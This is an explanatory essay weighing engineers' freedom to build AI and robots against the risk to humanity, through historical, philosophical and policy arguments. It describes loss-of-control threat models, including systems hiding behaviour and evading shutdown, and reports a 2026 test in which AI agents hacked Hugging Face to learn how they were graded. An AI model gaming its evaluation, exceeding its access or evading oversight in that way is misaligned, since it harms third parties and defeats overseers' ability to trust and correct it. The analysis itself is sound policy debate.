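# Should engineers be free to build AI and robots that might endanger humanity?

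## Which robots, which dangers and which freedoms are in question

Engineers who build robots and artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves what to work on. Whether they should keep this freedom is disputed, because some researchers and some heads of leading AI companies think such machines could one day endanger humanity. The dispute is partly about facts, above all how likely such a disaster is. It is also about who, if anyone, may tell an engineer to stop, whether colleagues, funders or the state.

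People in this dispute can easily misunderstand one another because "robot", "danger" and "freedom" each have several meanings. A factory arm that breaks a worker's wrist and a program that copies itself across the internet call for different remedies. A ban on selling a machine still leaves its inventor free to study it.

### Robots and AI systems

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence from a human operator. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism" with a degree of autonomy, which moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means doing a task based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. ISO therefore classes an arm that a technician steers by remote control as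 a "robotic device", not a robot. A machine that cooks or cleans in a private home counts as a service robot.

An AI system is software that performs tasks requiring perception, planning or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats robots and AI as overlapping sets. The typical industrial robot is a robot without AI because it follows a fixed script with minimal sensing and no learning. Factories were installing around 500,000 of these a year in 2019. A chatbot is AI without a robot body, while a self-driving car is both a robot and an AI system.

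A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance across almost all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, uses a similar threshold and describes building superintelligence in the coming decade as the stated goal of many leading AI companies.

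### Three ways in which a machine can endanger people

The most familiar danger is injury by fault or accident, such as when a robot arm swings while someone is reaching into its cage, or a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian. The harm is roughly limited to people within the machine's reach, and survivors, insurers and courts can work out afterwards what went wrong. A software fault in a whole fleet of household robots would be worse, but the maker could still recall them or switch them off. Existing law already covers much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who work on ethics and policy tend to underestimate how far current rules, such as product liability, can reach.

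Engineers also build some robots to kill. These robots do harm when they work properly, so better engineering does not remove the objection to them and may strengthen it. Much depends on how much control people keep over the decision to attack. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty distinguished weapons that need a human to start the attack, weapons that attack unless a human stops them, and weapons that attack with no human involved. Since 2014, states have argued in meetings under the Convention on Conventional Weapons over whether the laws of war are enough to govern such machines or whether a preventive ban is needed.

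Loss of control is a different matter. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, and it threatens humanity only if it happens on a very large scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They list three things that would all have to be present:

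- **Capability.** The system would need abilities such as planning over long periods, hiding its behaviour from overseers and evading attempts to shut it down.
- **Propensity.** It would have to tend to use those abilities harmfully, either because somebody directed it to or because training had left it with a goal that nobody intended.
- **Opportunity.** People would have to deploy it where it had enough access and permission to do damage, for instance with control over cloud computing or an energy grid.

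An AI can learn a goal its designers did not intend, as happened in a small experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place, and during training nobody could have told that apart from learning to fetch a coin. The mistake did no harm in a game, but the worry is that a system able to resist correction could make the same kind of mistake.

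Some authors define loss of control more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both an active kind, in which AI systems undermine control measures, and a passive kind, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they have ceded control. The debate over engineers' freedom is mainly about the active kind, on which experts disagree sharply. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates such scenarios as weakly plausible on present evidence and gives this as a reason to keep watching for the abilities they would require.

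One machine can pose all three dangers. An armed drone may crash into its own crew, or it may hit the people its makers meant it to hit. If a general-purpose AI model controls the drone, it may also keep flying after its operators order it home. Even that last failure is a local disaster unless it spreads to many systems and nobody can reverse it.

### Capek, Asimov and Wiener

The oldest version of the fear is of robots with physical bodies. Karel Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920, introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. In the play, factory workers assemble robots from artificial flesh, much as they would assemble a car. The robots take over the world's work, then revolt and kill every human but one.

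In the third act the robots have surrounded the factory, and the people who built them argue about blame. Domin, the general manager, still regrets nothing, because he wanted to free mankind from degrading labour. Alquist, the head of construction, calls it a crime to have made robots at all and blames everyone in the room, himself included, for acting out of selfishness, for profit and for progress. Dr Gall, a scientist, confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more like people. He knew what might follow, and he did it because "the experiment was my own". Busman, who keeps the accounts, thinks Gall's few hundred hardly matter beside the millions of ordinary robots, and that demand, not the management, controls the output. Domin's wife Helena has burnt both copies of the manufacturing formula to put an end to the factory. She did it too late to prevent the revolt,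 and it deprived the builders of the one thing they had left to bargain with. The argument today still involves scientific curiosity, market pressure, the promise of ending drudgery and the destruction of dangerous knowledge.

The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined a technical remedy in his story "Runaround" (1942), which first set out the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. In later fiction Asimov added a law that ranks above these and forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

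People still quote the laws as though they were a code of ethics for the field, but they are product specifications that govern only how a robot behaves. They place no duty on the engineer, who may build any robot, in any number and for any buyer, as long as it contains the laws. Codes that bind engineers themselves came much later. The laws also depend on engineers knowing how to put a rule like "do not injure a human being" into a machine so that it holds in every situation, and whether they can do this is a large part of the present dispute. Even in "Runaround", the laws fail because of human choices. The makers have strengthened one robot's self-protection because it was expensive, somebody gives it an order too casually, and it runs in circles because the order conflicts with its self-protection.

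Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) shifted the worry from the machine's body to its purpose. He began by arguing that machines can produce things people did not put into them. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. A machine that learns can surprise its designer, and one that acts faster than people think can finish the job before anybody understands what it is doing, so human criticism may come long after it could have helped.

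Wiener drew his best-known warning from this. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A more serious example was a machine that learns to wage war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Neither danger requires malice or rebellion, and whether the machine has a robot body matters little.

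### Why the argument moved from robots to software

Wiener's reasoning applies to any fast, capable system with a goal, and the systems that now fit it best are programs. A robot can harm only what is within its physical reach, while software with an internet connection can reach banks, power stations and other computers. Anyone who has the files can also copy the software, which nobody can do with a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that flexible and autonomous systems are more likely than narrow ones to raise new problems. It also says that AI will probably affect humanity more than robotics will, although robots worry the public more.

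*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That scenario involves no robots, but roboticists are still part of the dispute because the software that plans a robot's movements increasingly comes from the same research as other AI, and a method invented for one often works for the other.

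### Four freedoms

Engineering freedom is the freedom to choose what to research, build, publish and sell without prior permission. A rule can take away one of these four freedoms while leaving the others almost untouched.

Suppose a university group finds a training method that lets a household robot learn chores from videos of people doing them, many times faster than before. This is capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from research on making them safe. The group first inquires, by asking whether the idea works and running small trials. It then builds, by training a full-size model and putting it into a robot. It publishes a paper, perhaps with the code and the trained model, and a company then sells the robot.

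Suppose a safety authority bans sales of the robot until tests show that its grip cannot hurt a child. This restricts only selling, so the group can still study the method, improve the robot and publish everything. If a government instead forbids release of the trained model because the same method would help to make autonomous weapons, it restricts publication, but the company may still sell robots with the model locked inside. Requiring a permit for training runs above a certain size restricts building but does not affect smaller runs. An ethics committee that refuses to let the group test a prototype in family homes restricts inquiry, but only that one experiment.

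The distinction matters legally because many constitutions protect freedom of inquiry, which includes asking questions, experimenting and publishing, whereas states routinely regulate what people may sell. In AI, though, inquiry is hard to separate from building. Often the only way to find out what a very large model can do is to train one, so requiring a permit to build it means, in practice, requiring a permit for the experiment.

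### Five forms of constraint

Constraints also differ in strength, roughly according to what happens to an engineer who ignores them. The weakest is a voluntary code, which sets out duties that a profession or company accepts. Someone who breaks it risks a bad reputation or, at most, expulsion from a professional society. Peer review is stronger because colleagues examine a project or paper beforehand and can withhold approval, although the author may find another journal or employer. Under a funding condition, a research council pays only for work that meets its terms, which can be decisive for a university laboratory but irrelevant to a company that finances its own models.

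Under a licensing law, nobody may develop or release the product until a public body permits it. This is called approval regulation. A prohibition allows no permits, but it can be temporary. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support.

Most constraints on AI developers at the start of 2026 were near the weak end of this ranking. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. The ranking is only a rough guide, because a funding condition from a field's only funder can be more restrictive than a licence that officials grant to every applicant. The Stanford Encyclopedia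 of Philosophy also describes a significant risk that regulation of AI will remain ineffective against economic and political power.

### The four positions

Defenders of engineering freedom think engineers should research, build, publish and sell without asking permission, and answer afterwards for any harm they cause. Advocates of self-restraint want the profession to decide, through codes and shared expectations, which work its members take on. Advocates of legal limits think the public should decide, and that engineers should work within bounds the state sets and enforces. Prohibitionists want to stop research that leads to superintelligence. The computer scientist Bill Joy was a forerunner of this position with an essay he published in 2000.

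## The case for leaving engineers free to build

The case for engineering freedom rests on four premises, though few defenders give them equal weight. First, nobody can tell beforehand which research will be useful or dangerous. Second, most of the harm from a technology comes from how people use it, and the law can punish harmful uses. Third, restrictions prevent useful machines from being built, and this loss is easy to miss. Fourth, the power to decide what others may build is dangerous whoever holds it.

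### Nobody knows in advance which research will matter

From the late 1930s, a movement among British scientists wanted to steer research towards public needs, encouraged by reports of successful planning in the Soviet Union. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought this was impossible. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared research to a group assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers each take a share of the pieces home, they get nowhere, because few of one person's pieces fit together. They do best working side by side, where each can see every piece the others place and look for one that now fits. If a supervisor assigned every move, the group would be no more effective than one person. Scientists follow each other's progress through published results, and nobody at the centre knows enough to choose the next step for everyone.

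Polanyi argued that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," and his main example was the theory of relativity. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory might have. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published it forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could hardly have chosen his problem with such uses in mind, and Polanyi concluded that nobody could have chosen it for him on those grounds either.

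Polanyi also described a plan that failed. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The exercise petered out after a year, and its call for a strong school of analytical chemistry never reached him, though he was a professor of chemistry at Manchester. This is one episode, told by an opponent of planning. Because the plan was meant to encourage research, it is also weak evidence about plans to stop some research.

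The relativity example can also support restrictions on research, because the use that nobody foresaw was a bomb. If scientists cannot predict the benefits of their work, they cannot promise that it will do no harm. Polanyi's defenders can answer that governments deciding what to ban cannot predict these uses either. A government worried about weapons in 1905 would have had no reason to single out relativity, and by the time it had one, it could have regulated the bomb project instead.

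For AI, the scope of the argument is a bigger problem. Polanyi expressly set aside industrial and government laboratories, but companies build most frontier models, and their managers choose the goals that staff work towards. His argument therefore supports a university researcher's freedom of inquiry much better than a company's freedom to build. He also thought scientists should answer to one another. In his "republic" they referee one another's papers, decide one another's appointments, and judge work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, but not by its safety. He granted that a society can stop a whole branch of science, as the Soviet Union stopped genetics for 25 years, though he thought it impossible to steer science.

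### Punishing harmful uses

Someone who accepts Polanyi's point can still want protection from harm, and the usual proposal is to apply the law to how people use a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a fraud in which an attacker uses AI to search social media profiles, pick an employee of a large company and write that person a convincing email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a model has no way to distinguish a fraudster's request for a persuasive email from a salesman's. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

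Limiting what companies may release is also arguably unfair, because it burdens the people who make a tool and everyone who would have used it well, in order to hinder a few criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, say such measures need a stronger justification than ordinary law. They say the same of measures that restrict an activity before any harm has appeared, or that bypass normal lawmaking through emergency declarations and executive orders.

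Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is encryption. The US government restricted the export of encryption software, proposed a back door for reading private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption now secures online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that history offers other lessons too. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted much wider surveillance by the FBI.

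In April 2025, Governor Greg Gianforte of Montana signed the first state "right to compute" act, which creates a legal presumption in favour of builders. It protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes as part of the rights to property and free expression. The state may restrict such use only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on speech. The act lists some interests that qualify, including action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. As an exception for safety, it requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards.

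The American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, has since drafted a similar model bill, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding the right to the state constitution. Such laws bind only the state that passes them and its local authorities, so Congress could still require a federal permit to train a large model in Montana. Montana's safety duty is also narrow, since it applies only after someone deploys a system and does not cover the training of a frontier model. Montana could argue in court that a restriction serves a compelling interest in preventing a catastrophe, but it would also have to show that the restriction was necessary, which is hard for a harm that has never happened.

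A rule that punishes only harmful uses doesn't cover harm that happens before anybody uses the product. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test graded them. No customer was using them, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Defenders of the rule can reply that breaking into another company's computers is already a wrong, whether or not it happens in a laboratory, and that OpenAI should pay for it. That is a good reply for harm on this scale, but it weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company can pay no more than it owns. Liability for a trillion dollars of damage gives a developer little more reason to be careful than liability for just enough to bankrupt it.

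### Counting the cost of what nobody builds

Max More, a philosopher who wants technology to extend human life and abilities, proposed a rule for deciding when restrictions do more good than harm. He developed it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm can justify limits before there is proof of it. He complained that people who use that principle imagine the worst a new technology could do and assume that going without it will do no harm.

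Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. That person must estimate the benefits people would lose, and must treat natural risks such as disease the same way as risks from technology. Decision makers should consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. Even then, they should allow for people's ability to adapt, keep the measure proportionate and set a date to review it. He preferred compensation and repair to prohibition, arguing that people learn by acting as well as by planning.

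If a regulator bans a robot that lifts frail patients out of bed, on the grounds that it might drop someone, the ban protects the patients the robot would have dropped. Other patients will fall because no nurse was free, and nurses will go on injuring their backs, but nobody will trace these injuries to the ban. Max More wanted the calculation to include both the people a ban protects and the people it harms. He also wrote that wide use of the precautionary principle in the past would have left the world without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays, but he did not show that any regulator applying the principle would have forbidden them.

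The rule is inconsistent about human extinction. It ranks known and proven threats above hypothetical ones, and immediate threats above distant ones, so extinction by AI would rank near the bottom until it happened. Yet it also ranks irreversible harm above passing harm and requires decision makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value, which could put extinction at the top even if its probability were small. A follower of More can say that the rule allows limits as long as those who want them prove their case, but that doesn't settle what to do when neither side can prove anything. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013), which compares the two principles, describes the underlying choice as one between fixing problems along the way and resolving them before acting.

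In a 2005 lecture, More listed milder alternatives to restriction, such as industry standards, self-regulation and published report cards on companies. He particularly feared global regulation because it could impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone.

### Central control as the greater danger

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta, takes this fear further. He expects people to get most of their information through AI systems, so whoever controls those systems will influence what people read and believe. For this reason, he called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, in remarks quoted by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. Strict rules on developers would make it worse, because only large companies can afford to comply. He therefore wants many developers to build AI,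 and wants models that anyone can download and change. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez, adds that he wants governments to regulate specific applications and leave research alone.

LeCun has kept to this view since Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reported in French that on 16 September he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 1 October that he considered Amodei "deluded". He also thinks that company leaders who spread alarm do so for commercial reasons, because frightened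 governments may ban the open models that compete with theirs.

Others rejected the slowdown for different reasons. Business Today reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said no slowdown would happen, and that President Trump called the fears a "hoax" and warned that China would benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs a council of science advisers to the president, said that companies that think their unreleased models are dangerous should slow down on their own instead of asking the government to intervene. He defends companies against state intervention but accepts that a builder can have a duty to stop.

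LeCun's suspicion of Amodei's motives does little to show which of them is right, since either man could have a commercial interest and still be correct. Amodei's company might gain from rules that burden its rivals, but LeCun also runs a company, AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models.

LeCun's technical argument has a more serious gap. It shows at most that language models will not become dangerous in the way Amodei fears. But LeCun is trying to build systems that understand the physical world, and he wants robots that can do things nobody trained them to do. If he succeeds, his own machines will raise the question of control again. He answers that the wish to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not come with intelligence, and that engineers will give machines precise goals and built-in safeguards. However, an AI system can cause harm without wanting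 power. The agent in the coin experiment ran to the coin's old spot because it had learned a goal that its designers did not intend, and engineers have so far struggled to give machines precise goals.

Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and LeCun's argument about central control does not address this drawback. His supporters can reply that control by a few companies or governments may be just as hard to reverse.

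### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor share LeCun's worry about concentrated power, but they argue from the history of technology. "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world and still left people in charge. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, however fast the models improve, because people must turn them into products, test them and reorganise their work.

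On this view, the main policy choice is between nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI (for example through licences or bans on open models), and resilience, which prepares society so that accidents and attacks do less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. They also think restriction creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw exposes everyone, much as computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Windows in the 2000s. They estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a restriction would delay access by no more than that.

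Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the effort on defences that help whether or not AI causes the trouble. Suppliers of synthetic biology products would screen orders for dangerous material. Hospitals, schools and power companies would get help finding flaws in their software before attackers do. The programme's weak point is execution. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little of this work and is bad at the coordination it requires.

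Narayanan and Kapoor support the practical argument with a principle of liberal politics, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They count the belief in catastrophic AI among these, because nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. The principle lets a reasonable person refuse a licence requirement that rests on this belief, but it also lets a reasonable bystander refuse a risk that builders justify by the equally disputed belief that AI will not be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor partly meet this objection by preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out wrong. They admit that open models fail this test, since these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend them only cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

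Critics have also attacked the comparison with electricity. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers differ from those of earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its developers did not expect. In the Substack essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a slow effect on jobs does not show that AI resembles earlier inventions in other ways. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for offices to reorganise, so they rely on resilience alone for that protection.

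They conceded more in their newsletter in September 2026, after Amodei's call to slow down. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* responds to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In it, they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. They now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies run themselves as a way to "pace the frontier". These measures fall far short of requiring a licence to build, but the standards would apply inside the laboratory and leave companies less free than the original essay would have.

 

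*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, November 2026) makes a similar argument from environmental politics. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that workable remedies are less sweeping than the alarm suggests. They disclaim any expertise in AI, so their argument depends on how closely its risks resemble environmental ones.

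### Errors that leave nobody to correct them

The arguments so far assume that people can correct mistakes. Courts compensate victims, More's decision makers revisit their decisions, and resilient institutions recover from shocks. Nobody could do any of this after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for disasters of this kind. Past recoveries are weak evidence that we would survive such a disaster, because any civilisation that can look back on its history has survived so far.

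LeCun replies that there will be no sudden disaster. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) quotes him as saying in Seoul on 12 October that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system can appear all at once and rule humanity. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than making jet aircraft. This comparison assumes that an AI failure would not threaten everyone, which is in dispute. Engineers made flying safer partly by studying crashes, none of which threatened everyone.

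Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass this check, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem, in which people have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals.

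*AI as Normal Technology* treats the incidents of 2026 as support for this view, since the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. The early discovery does support it, but the agents were also bad at hiding their traces, and more capable agents may hide theirs better. The argument holds only if warning signs keep appearing early enough and people act on them.

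### Those who would accept replacement

A few researchers accept that machines may displace humanity but still oppose limits on building them. They do not think humanity's survival matters most, so their case does not depend on anyone surviving to correct mistakes.

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded future robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit its culture and carry it further than biological people could. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, has argued more recently that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He reasons that humanity has no common authority or agreed view that could hold the technology back, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will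 gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people can choose to see such machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

Even if all four steps are right, they predict succession without showing that it would be good. The first step also describes a political situation that advocates of limits are trying to change. The hardest objection is that an engineer who builds humanity's successor decides for billions of people who have not consented, whereas parents who make way for their children decide for themselves. The successors might also lack whatever makes human life valuable, such as conscious experience. Sutton's comparison with children suggests the reply that no generation approves the next one, and that parents do better to pass on good values than to insist on control. But AI successors might kill the people they replace, which children do not normally do.

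Hugo de Garis, a former AI researcher, doubted that argument could settle the question. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called people who want to build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction "Cosmists", and those who would stop them "Terrans". He sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings, and predicted the two camps would fight a war that killed billions.

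## The case for self-restraint, and the codes written for roboticists and AI engineers

David Sacks wanted to keep the government out when he said that companies worried about their own unreleased models should slow down by themselves. Advocates of self-restraint would make this a duty. They want engineers to hold back from dangerous work whether or not their employer agrees, and they want the profession to put in writing what its members will refuse to do. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) lists more than twenty sets of principles, including Asimov's laws. Most of them concern harm to individuals, such as injury, deception, unfair treatment and loss of privacy.

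### The duty to the public

One argument for self-restraint is that engineers are often the first to learn of a danger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the American space shuttle, advised against launching the next morning because the cold might stiffen the rubber seals. Hardly anyone else could have given that warning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Similarly, the people who train and test an AI model are usually the first to see it deceive its overseers or break out of a test.

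Engineers can also act sooner than legislators, who may spend years on a law. Desousa, Fichtner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stories for Robot Ethics Education*, a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, that policy cannot always keep up with technology or predict every problem, so engineers have to think about ethics while they design and test. An engineer can immediately decline to start a training run, but this achieves little if a colleague starts it instead, which is why advocates want a shared code. If every qualified engineer has accepted the same rule, the employer cannot find a willing replacement, and the engineer who refuses can point to the rule instead of a personal objection.

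Engineers' duty to protect the public is old. The first canon of the American Society of Agricultural and Biological Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* tells engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". Engineers must also serve employers and clients with fidelity, but "paramount" means that the public's safety, health and welfare come first. Iowa State University's *IEEE Code of Ethics*, a copy of an older code from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires engineers to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. *Ethical Principles*, a web page on engineering ethics, quotes a rule that if an engineer's judgement is overruled and the public is in danger, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

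Engineers may need no new code, since the old rules on endangering the public already cover a machine that could kill everyone, but those rules are hard to apply here. They set no threshold, so an engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand cannot tell from them whether the duty has begun. They also assume there is an authority to notify. While an engineer worried about a bridge can call a building inspector, one worried about a training run may find nobody with the power to stop it.

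Codes also differ in whom they bind. The philosopher Michael Davis distinguishes three kinds. Professional codes apply to every member of a profession, organisational codes apply only to members or employees of the body that adopts them, and institutional codes apply to anyone engaged in a certain activity, such as using a computer. He counts the IEEE's code as organisational, so it does not bind engineers outside the IEEE.

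### Advice without rules

In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project to map the ethical problems of its field. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed, and a group met in Genoa for most of a week early in 2006. The resulting *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) begins with the history of nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science, which had confronted their ethical problems only under pressure from dramatic events or public concern. In many countries, people had demanded that these fields be halted or strictly controlled. Gianmarco Veruggio, who had coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, wanted roboticists to address the ethics of their work earlier.

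The roadmap is not binding, and Veruggio explained that the Genoa group had no mandate to issue a declaration of principles. He wrote for the people who design, make and use robots. He looked only ten years ahead, so he considered it premature to discuss robot consciousness and free will. For that period, he advised professionals to follow the precautionary principle, though he agreed with a colleague that precaution should not paralyse science.

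For humanoid robots, Veruggio wanted standards committees to study technical and legal rules. He also wanted operators to be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly, and every robot to carry an identification number and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. He listed possible benefits of military robots, including that unemotional machines might act more ethically than soldiers, and problems, such as the unpredictability of machines that learn. He recommended public debate, working groups on international rules, and more critical thinking among researchers in military programmes, so that they would watch for "potential threats to humankind". That last recommendation comes closest to addressing danger to humanity as a whole, but he did not ask anyone to refuse military work.

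Veruggio also reported three attitudes that had emerged among roboticists since a symposium in 2004. Some took no interest in ethics because they considered their work purely technical. Others cared about immediate good and harm, such as helping elderly people. A third group thought about long-term, global questions. The examples given were the gaps between rich and poor countries and between young and old, and did not include human extinction.

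CERNA, a French advisory commission on the ethics of research in information technology, was just as modest about the authority of its 2014 recommendations, which Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017) summarise in *CERNA Mission and Context*. It addressed only researchers and engineers as they prepare, design and carry out a project. It declined to set new ethical standards because rules based on current moral judgement might soon be obsolete and nobody could foresee how robots would affect society, just as nobody in the early days of the car foresaw traffic jams. It asked research institutions to set up ethics committees that scientists could consult, and its members stress that the advice does not restrict freedom of research.

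The part of CERNA's advice most relevant to the present dispute concerns control. CERNA said researchers should work out when an operator may take over from a robot, when the robot may take over from the operator, and whether people should be able to switch off its autonomous functions. It left the answers open, and even raised the possibility that a machine should sometimes prevent an operator from retaking control, for instance when stress has impaired the operator's judgement. It was firmer that operators must never be mistaken about what state a robot is in. It also warned of a "moral buffer", operators' tendency to feel less responsible for what a machine does.

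Some of CERNA's strictest demands are that researchers consult their ethics committee if they want to imitate a living being almost perfectly, and that they make any enhancement of the human body reversible. It makes no equally specific demand about armed robots, which Grinbaum and colleagues discuss under "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. They ask researchers to concentrate on the risks, such as errors of perception and the difficulty of programming moral judgement.

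### Who answers for a robot

Four undergraduates at WPI wanted engineers to accept more responsibility than this. *A code of ethics for robotics engineers* (Ingram, Jones and colleagues, 2010), which they wrote with two co-authors, described a code still in development. According to the university's record of the project, also titled *A Code of Ethics For Robotics Engineers* (2010), the students revised their draft after showing it to other students, professors and working engineers. They proposed that WPI's robotics faculty and a student honours society adopt it. Even if both had agreed, the code would have bound a few dozen people at one university, and the only pressure to follow it would have been their colleagues' opinion.

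The students had compared existing engineering codes and found that none made engineers responsible for what their creations do. Their first principle makes engineers responsible for the actions and uses of everything they help create. In *Code of Ethics for Robotics*, a later student paper from New Zealand, Almand wrote that this principle fills the gap. Almand gave the example of the atomic bomb, whose builders had to ask themselves whether they were responsible for its use. Taken literally, the principle would make a roboticist responsible for a crime that a stranger commits with a second-hand robot. Almand proposed a narrower rule, under which engineers answer for what they choose to make and whom they sell it to, but not directly for what the buyer does with it. Both rules assume that either the builder or the buyer controls the machine.

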